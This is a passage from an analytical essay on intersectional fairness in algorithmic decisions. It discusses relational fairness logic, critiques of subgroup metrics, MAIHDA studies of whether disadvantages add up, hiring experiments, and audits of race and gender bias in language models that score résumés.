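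Membership of this protected group really is relational. A woman enters it when her only female manager leaves, although nothing about her has changed. (The formula has a small trap, because "all her managers" is automatically true of someone who has none. As written, it puts the chief executive in the protected group, so an auditor should also require at least one manager.)

The logic still needs attributes, however. SameGroup compares two people's recorded groups, which someone has to supply first. Farnadi and colleagues point out that ordinary fairness tests are a special case of theirs, in which the formula is Female(v). Once a computer has evaluated the formula for every employee, the results could go into another column of the original table. The formula's advantage is that it shows how the results were derived and gives updated ones when the managers change.

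Farnadi and colleagues also built a program, FairPSL, that makes decisions under such a constraint. It lets statements be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Take the rule that an employee is qualified if her manager thinks well of her. If the manager's good opinion has a value of 0.9 and the employee's qualification 0.6, the rule is off by 0.3. The program looks for the values that minimize the weighted total of these gaps while keeping the risk difference within δ. They tested it only on artificial data, where its decisions were accurate and fair by their measures. A later program, described in *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures* (2020), learns the rules from data, so nobody has to write them all by hand.

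### Comparing the models

| | Can it express interaction? | Can a category's meaning change? | What data does it need? | Does it yield an audit statistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutive diagram | It can show a link, but not its size | Yes | Evidence about norms, beliefs and practices | No |
| Causal abstraction | Yes | Yes, by changing the alignment | Experiments, and a theory of what race consists in | Yes, if causal consistency holds |
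| Network | Yes, even from separate preferences | No | Everyone's ties and attributes | Yes, gaps in popularity |
| Hypergraph | Only with an added outcome | A group changes with its members | Lists of members | Not for discrimination |
| Relational logic | Yes, by combining conditions | Groups defined by relations can change, basic attributes can't | A database of people and relations | Yes, such as the risk difference |

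The network model and relational logic produce statistics easily because they take each person's race and gender as given. They still add something the critics wanted, because they can include colleagues and managers, whom the lender's usual table leaves out. A lender could apply relational logic quite soon by recording which officers handled each application, then testing whether Black women do worse when none of those officers was Black or a woman. This would test relations between applicants and officers without assuming that an applicant's race itself consists in relations.

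Constitutive diagrams follow the relational view most closely, but they don't measure anything. An auditor could still use a diagram of what "woman" involves in a particular town to decide what to look for, as she could use Bowleg's interviews. However, without a rule for what belongs in it, a diagram gives people who already doubt the relational view no reason to change their minds.

Causal abstraction seems to me the most promising approach for testing whether gender is the same thing across races, though its inventors don't use it for this.

 

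An auditor could separately vary several markers of gender, such as a first name and a period of parental leave, on loan applications from both Black and white applicants. Suppose that among white applicants the penalty is 2 points for a woman's name and 18 for parental leave, while among Black applicants it is 18 for the name and 2 for the leave. The average gender penalty is 10 points for both races, so an additive model would fit those averages perfectly. Yet the lender would be reacting mainly to parental leave among white applicants and mainly to the name among Black applicants, so the term "gender penalty" would cover two different things.

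A defender of separate variables could describe this result as an interaction between race and each marker, and the data would be consistent with that description. But given the experiment, she would have to give up the claim that the gender coefficient measures the same penalty for every woman, even without settling what gender is.

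## Moving the analysis outside the model

Crossing the columns, adding an interaction term and recording who manages whom are all ways of describing the lender's applicants better. Some critics think no description of the applicants would be enough, because intersectionality is a theory of power. The table records whom the lender refused, but not who chose the lending rules, why some applicants have less money to begin with, or how a refusal affects them. This objection would apply even if the penalties for race and gender added up exactly.

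### Attributes and oppressions

In 2022, Kong summed up the practice of comparing every intersectional subgroup in two words, parity and attributes. The practice is still current, and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, from November 2026, also forms its groups by crossing attributes.

Kong objects to the focus on attributes because the theory concerns intersecting *oppressions*, such as racism and sexism. In an example she takes from Crenshaw's later work on domestic violence, services built around white middle-class women did little for many women of colour, who found it hard to leave abusive partners because of poverty, child care, a lack of job skills, biased employers and a shortage of translated material. She argues that dividing the women into finer groups doesn't help any of them leave.

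That is true, but dividing them can show where to look. A shelter that counted how many speakers of each language it turned away would soon learn that it needed interpreters. Somebody still has to find the reason behind the count, and on this point Kong's complaint does apply to the lender. A 40% approval rate for Black women could come from a rule about neighbourhoods, sexism at one branch or a co-signer requirement, and each needs a different remedy.

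Kong also tries to trace the errors that Gender Shades found to their source. Face datasets include few Black women, perhaps because the online workers who collect the pictures think of white men when someone asks for human faces. Engineering teams made up mostly of white men may not notice. The online workers are badly paid and risk a ban if they don't follow instructions.

Parts of this are conjecture, and an analysis of power needs evidence as much as a statistical analysis does. The government benchmark that Buolamwini and Gebru criticized consisted of public figures, so its gaps may have more to do with who becomes prominent than with who collected the pictures. Both explanations point to causes outside the dataset, as Kong would expect, but hiring different people to collect the pictures would address only the second.

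### Three Black women and thirty white men

Kong also argues that parity is not the same as fairness. She imagines a philosophy graduate programme that uses an algorithm to choose its students. Thirty white men and three Black women apply, and the algorithm admits a third of each group, ten white men and one Black woman. Kong thinks this result is unfair, despite the equal rates, because it reproduces the shortage of Black women in philosophy. In a 2018 survey, Black people made up 1.1% of philosophy PhDs, compared with 8.8% of all doctorates. She would have the algorithm admit two of the three Black women, or even all of them.

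Suppose the programme has eleven places and no other applicants:

| Black women admitted | White men admitted | White men's rate ÷ Black women's rate | Black women's share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 (33%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 1.00 | 9% |
| 2 of 3 (67%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 0.45 | 18% |
| 3 of 3 (100%) | 8 of 30 (27%) | 0.27 | 27% |

Equal admission rates always give the class the same mix as the applicants, here 9% Black women. So Kong is right that parity in admissions can't correct anything that happened earlier. Both of her alternatives fail the four-fifths rule because they admit white men at too low a rate. No choice of subgroups would remove this conflict, because Kong and the defender of parity want different results for the same two groups.

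The example tells against approval-rate parity only. It leaves out how well qualified the applicants are. If all three Black women were qualified, having persisted in a discouraging field, and so were eight of the white men, admitting exactly those eleven people would satisfy error-rate parity. Kong wants more than that. She wants the programme to favour Black women in order to counteract the field's hostility to them, which is a case for corrective preference and needs its own defence. (It also faces a legal obstacle in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023.)

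With three applicants, one year's admissions would also give almost no evidence of which policy the programme was following. If each applicant had an independent one-in-three chance of admission, the programme would admit none of them about 30% of the time and at least two of them about 26% of the time.

No admissions policy can admit a fourth Black woman when only three apply. Kong attributes the shortage to having few Black women professors to act as mentors, departments that don't take topics such as Black feminist thought seriously, and a culture that discourages undergraduates from applying. Most of this happens before the algorithm processes any applications. The example therefore supports her argument about oppressions better than it supports a particular admission rate.

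Kong applies the same reasoning to mortgages. In 2017 US lenders rejected 18.4% of Black applicants and 8.8% of white ones. She attributes the gap to the legacy of slavery and segregation, stereotypes of the typical homeowner, and the design of credit scores. But a loan differs from a place on a course, because a borrower who can't repay is left with a debt and a worse credit record. A lender that simply lowered its threshold for Black women would help some of them and hurt others. Cheaper loans, or better evidence about who can repay, would be safer ways to act on her argument.

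She calls removing bias from an algorithm *weak* fairness, and using algorithms to challenge oppression *strong* fairness. For example, a program that predicts reoffending could direct help with poverty or addiction to the people it flags, whereas courts now use such scores to decide how long to lock them up. Similarly, the lender might use a model to search for good borrowers whom ordinary credit scores overlook.

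### What thirty papers discussed

Kong's description of the field rests on a handful of papers. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) checked it against a larger set in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", found 75 relevant papers and kept the 30 that had appeared in AI venues. They then took six themes from a book on intersectionality by Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge and wrote three or four questions for each. A paper counted as engaging with a theme if it answered at least one of that theme's questions, even implicitly.

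| Theme | One of its questions | Papers that engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Do the authors consider combinations of social categories? | 97% |
| Social inequality | Do they acknowledge what their work implies for inequality? | 83% |
| Social justice | Do they state a commitment to it? | 83% |
| Relationality | Do they discuss relationships between groups or structures? | 60% |
| Social context | Do they name their own social position? | 57% |
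| Social power | Do they mention power? | 53% |

Almost half the papers failed to answer any of the four questions about power, even though mentioning power was enough to answer the easiest one. Of the papers that cited writing on intersectionality, 64% answered at least one, compared with 25% of those that didn't, although only eight papers were in the second group. Raising the threshold to three questions cut the share of papers counted as engaging with relationality from 60% to 7%, or two papers.

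The 57% figure for context is based on questions about the researchers' own position in society and how it shaped their work, so it doesn't measure how many papers studied the history behind a disparity. A detailed history of housing segregation would fail if its authors wrote nothing about themselves. Ovalle and colleagues list Kong's paper among those that don't discuss the researchers' own position.

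Ovalle and colleagues give no figure for how many researchers involved the people their systems affect. Involvement is one of four questions under complexity, and a paper could pass on complexity just by looking at combinations of race and gender. They found that few of the papers they reviewed combined technical work with social action. One exception they praise is a project in which researchers built datasets and models with activists who record killings of women.

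Three people coded 11 of the papers and agreed 83% of the time on average, but some of the other 19 may have had only one reader. The results also describe only what researchers published, and Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't everything those researchers did or thought.

One of their criticisms is that papers that do discuss power often attribute it to the AI system and leave out the people who built it. An auditor who writes that "the algorithm disadvantages Black women" hides that a manager chose what the algorithm should maximise.

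### Recommendations for practitioners

Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, set out to turn such criticism into advice. They collected all 268 papers that mentioned intersectionality at two conferences on AI and society, and kept 63 that used it in the broader sense. From these they extracted 206 recommendations, which they grouped into five themes:

- Work with other disciplines before settling the technical details.
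- Record the team's own position in society, and whose views it lacks.
- Give affected communities a share in decisions, and pay them.
- Analyse who gains from the system, who may suffer and who has a say.
- Question what data and metrics can contribute.

Vethman and colleagues' last theme includes the *zero question*, which is whether AI suits the problem at all. The lender's team would ask this before tuning anything. It would also ask women whose applications the lender had rejected to help define what counts as harm, and pay them for it. The team would consider how people complain, too. Vethman and colleagues describe research on borrowers in India, where a technical system for accountability didn't fit people's circumstances. The researchers proposed collective, anonymous complaints instead. Someone who is ashamed of a debt, or afraid of losing credit, may never use an individual appeal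 form.

Vethman and colleagues tried out the advice on 27 people at a Dutch research institute, including data scientists, managers and a human rights lawyer. Several doubted that they had the authority to follow it. One said that most projects try to do as much as possible with the available data and don't ask whether the analysis is worth doing. Others wanted a checklist, or asked how anyone could examine so many intersections. The participants were volunteers with an interest in the subject, so less willing colleagues would probably raise more objections. The researchers admit that the affected communities whom the advice would bring into every project had not yet evaluated it.

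Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, offer ten desiderata, or things a responsible team should aim for. Here they are in shortened form, with an invented example of each for the lender:

| Desideratum | At the lender |
|---|---|
| 1. Question the neutrality of decisions | Ask what a credit history omits, such as debts a woman managed in her husband's name |
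| 2. State the designers' standpoint | Publish who built the model and whose experience the team lacked |
| 3. Name oppression precisely | Write "sexism at the southern branch", not "model bias" |
| 4. Question social categories | Ask what "Black" covers, and let applicants describe themselves |
| 5. Don't rank oppressions | Don't drop a group just because it is hard to measure |
| 6. Map power | Establish who sets the approval threshold and who can overrule it |
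| 7. Expect small changes to affect groups differently | Before raising the threshold, find out who would lose a loan and what that would cost them |
| 8. Fit the purpose to the context | Check that the model meets a need borrowers have, and consider not using it |
| 9. Examine privilege | Check whether the model overrates white men's chances of repaying |
| 10. Use algorithms constructively | Look for areas that lenders neglect |

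Several of these proposals call for more measurement. The ninth would add a useful statistic to most audits, which tend to examine whom the lender wrongly refused but not whom it wrongly approved. Mirsch and colleagues concede that their proposals are often complex and costly to carry out, and that nobody has yet studied how feasible they are.

### Deciding not to deploy

Mirsch and colleagues want teams to consider using no model at all, whereas statistical criteria usually presuppose that the lender will use one. They think a team should fix harms that the system itself causes, but be ready to refuse or withdraw it when the foreseeable harms come mainly from social conditions it can't change, or when preventing them would take knowledge or resources that no algorithm can supply.

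If taken literally, the requirement about social conditions would rule out almost any credit model in an unequal society. If Black women have smaller savings because of past discrimination, neither a scoring formula nor a loan officer can change that, so the requirement would rule out human lending too. Mirsch and colleagues also give a more workable standard, that deployment shouldn't reinforce or intensify oppression. Applying it means comparing the algorithm with whatever would replace it. If the algorithm approves 40% of Black women who apply, withdrawing it would mean ten fewer loans per hundred of these applicants if loan officers would approve 30%, and ten more if they would approve 50%.

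Not deploying a system is a more attractive option when the system mainly imposes burdens. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Vethman and colleagues recount, the authorities unfairly targeted 26,000 families for fraud with the help of algorithms, and people with dual nationality suffered disproportionately. Those families would have lost nothing if the authorities had never pursued them. Microsoft's decision to retire its gender-guessing feature was similarly easy to defend because few people needed it. Not deploying a lending system is harder to defend because many people need loans.

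### Why racism is not sexism with a different column

Wang (2025) focuses more on measurement in *Identities are not Interchangeable*. Technical papers often introduce a protected attribute A, "e.g., race or gender", as if it made no difference which. Wang illustrates the problem with a test for stereotypes in language models. To enlarge the test, its makers took sentences such as "Women should not be in the STEM fields" and substituted every other group. This produced "Asians should not be in the STEM fields", which is not a stereotype anyone holds and may be the reverse of one.

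Some of the differences she describes would matter to the lender:

- *Segregation.* American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender. A search for addresses that act as a stand-in for race is sensible, but the same search for gender would find little.
- *Errors in the labels.* If the lender estimates race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names, the two estimates go wrong in different ways, so a correction for one won't fix the other.
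- *People outside the categories.* Counting a multiracial applicant in two racial groups can be informative. Counting a nonbinary applicant as both a man and a woman could be harmful.
- *Law.* US courts examine a government's use of race more strictly than its use of gender, so a public lender might be able to defend an adjustment for women but not the same one for Black applicants.

Wang asks researchers to justify carrying a method over from one attribute to another, but she doesn't ask for a separate method for each. She thinks reusing a method can do good, as when applying the usual measures of wage gaps to disability draws attention to a group that such research often overlooks.

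Her case study is a chatbot that teaches algebra. It should treat boys and girls alike, but it might rightly give students from different cultures different word problems, because familiar examples can help them learn. Learning ability probably matters more than either gender or culture, and marital status hardly matters at all. Analysts test combinations of attributes only when they have a specific hypothesis about them. A lender's team that followed this model would examine neighbourhood rules for race and career breaks for gender. It would test the two together if, for example, it suspected that officers read a career break differently in a Black woman's application. This keeps the number of subgroups manageable, but it misses any harm that nobody suspected.

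### The case for numbers

Defenders of subgroup metrics can fairly say that courts and regulators need figures. New York's hiring law requires a table of ratios. Himmelreich and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act encourages developing benchmarks and measurement methods. Wang describes compliance with discrimination law as one of the biggest reasons people put fairness methods into practice. Crenshaw's own cases also support the defenders, since the women who sued General Motors wanted a court to look at Black women specifically.

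Ovalle and colleagues answer that designers who aim at legal standards inherit the law's faults. They cite the legal scholar Alan Freeman, who argued that US law treats discrimination as the act of a perpetrator and overlooks the conditions its victims live in. They also find it odd that researchers cite Crenshaw while building on the kind of law she criticised. These objections are a good reason not to treat legal compliance as proof of fairness, but statistics are still worth bringing to court.

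A more damaging objection is that broad requirements are hard to fail. Himmelreich and colleagues set requirements that a statistical measure can fail, and weighting gaps by group size does fail them. But no calculation could show that a lender had failed to "map power". The lender could claim to have done so by publishing a page about its team and holding two workshops, without changing its 40% approval rate for Black women.

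Mirsch and colleagues reply in advance that they are offering points of orientation and that intersectionality resists checklists. Their side can add that metrics are open to empty compliance too. Ferrara points out that a model can approve two groups at the same rate while reasoning about them differently, with one bias cancelling another. His test trains a second program to guess people's group from the explanations of the first program's decisions. If it guesses better than chance, the first program fails. (The test is strict. A lender that applied a single income rule to everybody could fail it simply because incomes differ between groups.)

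Neither reply makes the desiderata easier to enforce. A lender could make them easier to enforce by turning them into promises and letting outsiders check whether it had kept them. For example, it might give a panel of refused applicants the power to block a change to the model, or announce in advance which audit result would lead it to withdraw the model.

Many of the structural inquiries that critics want have also started with disparity statistics. Kong's evidence about mortgages and philosophy consists largely of such statistics. Vethman and colleagues accept that Gender Shades worked as a signal of racism and sexism in image data and the tools built on it, but they warn against using the same measurements to certify a product as free of bias. Face recognition that works equally well on everyone can still be used for mass surveillance, and greater accuracy on Black women's faces could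 make it easier to track them. Equal error rates also don't give a woman a way to contest a false match.

The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Ovalle and colleagues don't reject subgroup fairness, and they value what they call "additive frameworks" when these lead to structural inquiry. By this term they mean comparisons between subgroups, which involve no adding. On the technical side, Foulds and colleagues write that fairness is "not a purely technical construct", and Himmelreich and colleagues accept that fairness probably requires more than estimating the properties of models. Mirsch and colleagues recommend audits that combine subgroup disparities with case studies.

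All of them could probably accept a procedure in which the lender publishes its four approval rates and treats the 40% as a reason to examine its rules and interview Black women it has refused. Suppose the lender learns from the interviews that officers demand a co-signer only from Black women, and that many of them then give up. The lender drops the demand and measures the rates again to see whether the change worked. Sometimes the lender would have to hold the interviews before measuring the rates.

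They would still disagree about when the lender could stop. If it eventually approved all four groups at the same rate and on the same terms, it would have done enough by the standard of approval-rate parity. Kong would want to know why Black women still applied with less money than white men, and whether the lender's loans were doing anything to change that.

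## How far disadvantage departs from addition in practice

Researchers have tested whether adding the separate disadvantages of race and gender predicts the combined disadvantage, using outcomes from body weight to job applications. In health surveys, the sum is often close. In US data, it tends to predict lower earnings than Black women actually have, and in some hiring experiments it ranks the four race-gender groups in the wrong order.

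### Why anyone would assume addition

The best argument for the additive model is statistical and has little to do with how oppression works. Averages for small groups are unreliable, but a model that adds up general penalties can estimate a small group's outcome from the records of much larger groups.

Suppose the lender's records cover 1,000 white men, 1,000 white women and 1,000 Black men, but only 20 Black women. An estimate of Black women's approval rate from those 20 alone will typically be off by about 11 percentage points by chance. Adding up the penalties from the other three groups instead gives a sampling error of about 2.4 points, plus an error the size of the interaction. Addition gives the better estimate unless the interaction is larger than about 10.7 points. At the original lender it is 15 points, so the estimate from the 20 women is better, though not by much. With 200 Black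 women, addition would be better only if the interaction were smaller than about 2.5 points.

The advantage grows with the number of attributes. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* uses an example with five attributes and 384 groups. A model with every interaction needs 384 coefficients, compared with 13 for an additive model. Even with 33,000 simulated people, about one group in ten has fewer than ten members.

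An analyst who prefers simple models may drop interactions that matter. Van Dusen, Nissen and Johnson (2024), in *Society's educational debts in biology, chemistry, and physics*, modelled the science test scores of 18,791 US college students by gender, race, ethnicity and whether their parents had been to college. They chose a fairly lenient rule for keeping interaction terms, because stricter rules can remove terms that represent large differences between groups.

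### Sorting people into strata

Much of the evidence for addition comes from a method called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy, or MAIHDA. "Discriminatory accuracy" means how well a person's group predicts her outcome, and is unrelated to discrimination in the sense of unfair treatment. The sociologist Clare Evans proposed the intersectional version in 2015, and *A multilevel approach to modeling health inequalities* (Evans, Williams and colleagues, 2018) applied it to the body mass index of 32,788 American adults.

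The method works like this:

1. Sort people into *strata*, one for each combination of attributes. Two genders, three racial or ethnic groups, and four levels each of education, income and age make 384 strata.
2. Fit a model that contains the strata but none of the attributes:

   y = β + u + e

   Here y is a person's outcome, β is the overall average, u is how far the average of her stratum lies from β, and e is how far she lies from the average of her stratum.
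3. Calculate the share of all variation that lies between strata:

   between-strata share = var(u) / [var(u) + var(e)]
4. Add the attributes to the model as separate terms, with no interactions. Now u measures how far a stratum's average lies from the additive prediction.
5. Calculate how much of the variation between strata the additive terms have removed:

   additive share = [var(u) before − var(u) after] / var(u) before

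Suppose the total variance is 100, of which 5 lies between strata, so the between-strata share is 5%. If the additive terms reduce that 5 to 0.5, the additive share is 90% of the between-strata variance, and the remaining 10% is interaction.

Those invented figures are fairly typical. In *Clarifications on the intersectional MAIHDA approach*, Evans, Borrell and colleagues (2024) collected results from recent studies and found that the between-strata share is usually below 10% and often below 5%. The additive share is usually above 80% and often above 90%. They conclude that patterns of inequality are mainly additive for many outcomes.

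Some studies find larger differences between strata. *Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain* divided 14,190 adults into 108 strata, which accounted for 12.4% of the variation in their body mass index. *Mental Health and the Intersection of Perceived Discrimination and Social Inequalities* reports shares of 6% to 8% for depressive symptoms, stress and exhaustion among German students. In *Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers*, the share was 23.2% for having a regular provider. Age accounted for 48.4% of that variation between strata, immigration status for 17.8%, income for 5.9%, race for 5.1% and gender for 5.0%. These total about 82%, although shares calculated one attribute at a time need not add up exactly.

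In northern Sweden, women with little education reported poor health and a great need for care. *Intersectional equity in health care* found no significant difference between the combined gaps in their use of care and the sum of the gender gap and the education gap.

### What the leftover part measures

Wilkes and Karimi (2024), in *What does the MAIHDA method explain?*, regard such high additive shares as a warning sign. The researcher defines the strata by race and gender and then uses the same variables to explain the differences between them, which looks circular. Evans and colleagues reply that air pollution is a feature of neighbourhoods, yet nobody thinks it circular to ask how much of the difference in health between neighbourhoods pollution accounts for.

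The reply is right, because the additive share need not be high. For the lender that approves only Black men and white women, separate terms for race and gender explain none of the variation between the four groups, so the additive share is zero.

Researchers also disagree about what a small leftover part would mean. Block and colleagues (2023) hold that if interactions were zero, we would have to conclude that intersectionality had no empirical support. Evans and colleagues think this reads too much into the leftover part. They take it to show how far a general statement, such as "Black respondents have worse health than white respondents", needs qualifying for particular strata. They also deny that splitting the variation into two parts separates its causes.

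This is the more sensible reading, but the additive share is a poor guide even to that. At the original lender, the approval rate for Black women is 15 points below what the other three groups predict, yet the additive share is 94% if the four groups are equally large. The share is so high because the analyst fits the additive terms to all four groups at once, and the low rate for Black women makes the general penalties for race and gender look larger. If a lender approves 40% of Black women and 80% of every other group, the additive share is still 67%, although nobody else faces any penalty. One group can therefore suffer serious harm even when the additive share is above 80%, especially if that group is one of hundreds of strata.

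The method does report a departure for each stratum as well as the overall share. But, like the pooled model of Foulds and colleagues, it pulls the departures of small strata towards zero:

reported departure = observed departure × var(u) / [var(u) + var(e) / n]

Here n is the number of people in the stratum. With the invented variances above, var(u) is 0.5 and var(e) is 95 once the model includes the additive terms. If a stratum lies 5 units from the additive prediction, its estimated departure is about 0.5 with 20 people and about 4.2 with 1,000. Finding few departures is therefore weak evidence that small groups have none.

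### Earnings

King's census tables showed Black women with far higher incomes than adding the separate penalties for race and gender would predict. Later work on earnings mostly points the same way. In *Double Jeopardy?*, Greenman and Xie (2008) found in the 2000 US census that the proportional gap between women's and men's earnings was smaller among racial minorities than among white people. Minority women therefore earned more than the separate penalties would predict, even when the penalties are measured as proportions. The same was true of King's figures for 1984, when white women's median income was 42% of white men's and Black women's was 65% of Black men's.

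In 1984 Black women still had the lowest median income of the four groups. The income gap between women and men can be small in a group where the men earn little.

Paul, Zaw and Darity (2022), in *Returns in the Labor Market*, studied the part of wage gaps that differences in workers' measured characteristics don't explain, rather than total earnings. They concluded that the penalties for race and gender can't readily be separated and added. The interaction between race and gender in this unexplained part can even have the opposite sign from the interaction in total earnings.

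Here is an invented example using hourly wages. The middle column shows what each group would earn if employers rewarded its qualifications as they reward white men's.

| | Actual wage | Wage its qualifications would earn | Unexplained gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | $30 | $30 | $0 |
| White women | $25 | $30 | −$5 |
| Black men | $25 | $27 | −$2 |
| Black women | $22 | $30 | −$8 |

Addition predicts a wage of $20 for Black women based on the other groups' actual wages, and they earn $2 *more* than that. But the unexplained gaps for white women and Black men add up to $7, and the gap for Black women is $8, so by this measure they do $1 *worse* than addition predicts. In this example Black women are better qualified than Black men, which raises their pay and hides part of the unexplained gap.

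Total earnings are the better measure of how much money people have to live on, and unexplained gaps come closer to measuring equal pay. Neither isolates discrimination. If discrimination affected who got qualifications, adjusting for them removes some of its effect, and if the records omit relevant skills, the unexplained gap includes things other than discrimination.

### Fictitious applicants

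Experiments avoid this problem by giving similar qualifications to everybody. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with about 4,900 résumés, employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants at these rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White-sounding names | 8.9% | 9.9% |
| Black-sounding names | 5.8% | 6.6% |

Addition predicts 6.8% for Black women, which is almost exactly right. It also correctly predicts that Black men will come last, since being a woman was a slight advantage here. "Stacking oppressions" would have put Black women last, because it assumes that every attribute people associate with disadvantage lowers the outcome, which the additive model doesn't assume.

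The close fit may be luck. The experimenters sent résumés with men's names almost exclusively to sales jobs, but sent those with women's names to clerical jobs too. In sales jobs alone, employers called back 8.4% of white women and 6.8% of Black women. Addition predicts 5.3% for Black women in these jobs, so the interaction is +1.5 points. The margin of error is nearly 4 points in either direction, so the experiment can't distinguish a substantial interaction from none.

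Interactions are generally hard to measure. With four equal groups, estimating the interaction takes four times as many applications as estimating the average race gap with the same precision. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They found almost no average gap between men and women, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An average across many employers can therefore look additive, or show no effect, even when few of the employers behave that way.

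### Language models that score résumés

Such experiments cost little to run on language models, so researchers can use samples large enough to detect small interactions. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, each with randomly chosen education, experience and skills, and a name that signalled race and gender. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to score each résumé from 0 to 100. They also calculated how often each group would score at least 80, as about 35% of all résumés did.

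| Compared with white men | Score | Chance of reaching 80 |
|---|---|---|
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 points |
| Black women, if effects added up | −0.08 | 0.0 points |
| Black women, actual | +0.38 | +1.7 points |

Addition gets the order wrong. It predicts that Black women will score slightly below white men, but they scored highest of all, and Black men scored lowest. A Black name lowered men's scores by 0.30 and raised women's by 0.16. (At the cut-off of 80, Black women's lead over white women is only 0.3 percentage points, which could be chance.)

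A single-axis test for race would have detected very little. Averaged over men and women, Black candidates scored only 0.07 points below white ones, because the advantage for Black women cancelled half of the penalty for Black men. GPT-3.5 also favoured women more, and penalised Black men less, when applicants lived in California or New York than when they lived in Florida, Georgia or Texas. Five states are too few to show that politics was the reason.

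The published version of the study added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

Another audit from 2024 also found that Black men fared worst, but its results are harder to interpret. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar they are. They added names to 554 real résumés and selected the 10% most similar to each of 571 job descriptions. With three models and nine occupations, they ran 27 tests for each pair of groups:

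| Comparison | Tests that favoured the first group | Tests that favoured the second group |
|---|---|---|
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% |

Wilson and Caliskan take this as evidence that the biases are more than the sum of a race bias and a gender bias. The table can't show that, because it reports how often a gap was statistically significant, not how large it was. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reanalyses the data as a case study in clearer reporting, starting with how severe the consequences of the screening are.

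Within each race, women's names won more tests than men's, but men's names won more when Wilson and Caliskan combined the races (51.9% against 11.1%). This may be because combining the races changes how high a white or Black candidate's résumé must rank to be in the top 10%.

The choice of names is a more serious problem. To reflect the US population, the main tests used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. White names won 85.1% of the tests for race. When the researchers used white names that were about as rare as the Black ones, Black names won 51.9% of the tests and white names 22.2%. Some of the apparent preference for white applicants may therefore have been a preference for common names.

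Newer audits use more names, along with other signals of race and gender. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names for eight groups, and gives the men and women of each racial group the same surname so that a gender gap can't come from the surname. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses 100 names for each of the four groups, and separately adds awards or roles in organisations that hint at race and gender. Researchers can then check whether a model reacts to a Black woman's name as it does to an award that suggests the applicant is a Black woman.

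### What the 2026 models do

Black men no longer seem to come last in every audit. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models whether to call applicants back for a phone interview. They used about 6,000 real job advertisements and 24,024 pairs of matched profiles for race, and twice as many pairs for gender. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants and men. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured white applicants or men, and most favoured Black applicants and women.

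Gao and colleagues give no separate rates for the four groups, but some algebra recovers part of what is missing. When the groups are equally large, these two equations hold whatever the interaction is:

white men − Black women = race gap + gender gap

white women − Black men = race gap − gender gap

The race gap here is the average rate for white applicants minus the average for Black applicants, and the gender gap is the average for men minus the average for women. The table applies the equations to GPT-3.5-turbo and the four models in the audit published in 2026. All figures are in percentage points. The last two columns are approximate because the researchers ran the race and gender tests separately.

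| Model | Race gap | Gender gap | White men − Black women | White women − Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 | +4.04 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 | −1.67 | −0.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 | −0.85 | −0.49 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 | −2.27 | −0.93 |

For Qwen, Gemma and GLM, Black women do better than white men, and Black men do better than white women, so the group that does worst must be either white men or white women. For GPT-5.4-mini, both average gaps are too small to distinguish from zero.

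This contradicts the idea that every marginalised identity brings a further penalty, but it is consistent with addition. If being Black and being a woman each raised the chance of a callback by a fixed amount, Black women would come first. The two averages aren't enough to calculate the interaction, which could be positive, negative or zero.

GPT-3.5 gave conflicting results in the two large audits. It favoured women when An and colleagues asked for a score, and men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. About a third of the résumés reached the cut-off in An's audit, while 91% of applicants got a yes from GPT-3.5-turbo in Gao's. The résumés and instructions also differed, and the model version may have too. On the yes-or-no task, Black women would have come last unless the interaction favoured them by more than about 3.8 points. An employer therefore can't rely on an audit of the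 same model on a different task to learn which group its software harms.

The audit in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés for six race and gender groups with résumés that had no name, and found effects that varied by model and job. For a human resources job, one version of Gemini penalised only Black men. That would be a switch, but the researchers call the finding exploratory because it didn't survive correction for the number of tests.

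These differences also matter in court. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues report, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Average gaps for race and gender would show how Black women fared compared with white men, but not whether they fared worse than Black men or white women.

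### Who should fare worst?

Psychologists have proposed several accounts of how disadvantages combine. One, *double jeopardy*, holds that people who belong to two subordinate groups face more discrimination than people who belong to one. *Racism in Europe* distinguishes an additive version, in which racism and sexism add up, from an interactive one, in which the identities combine into a distinctive new one. Both versions predict that minority women will fare worst.

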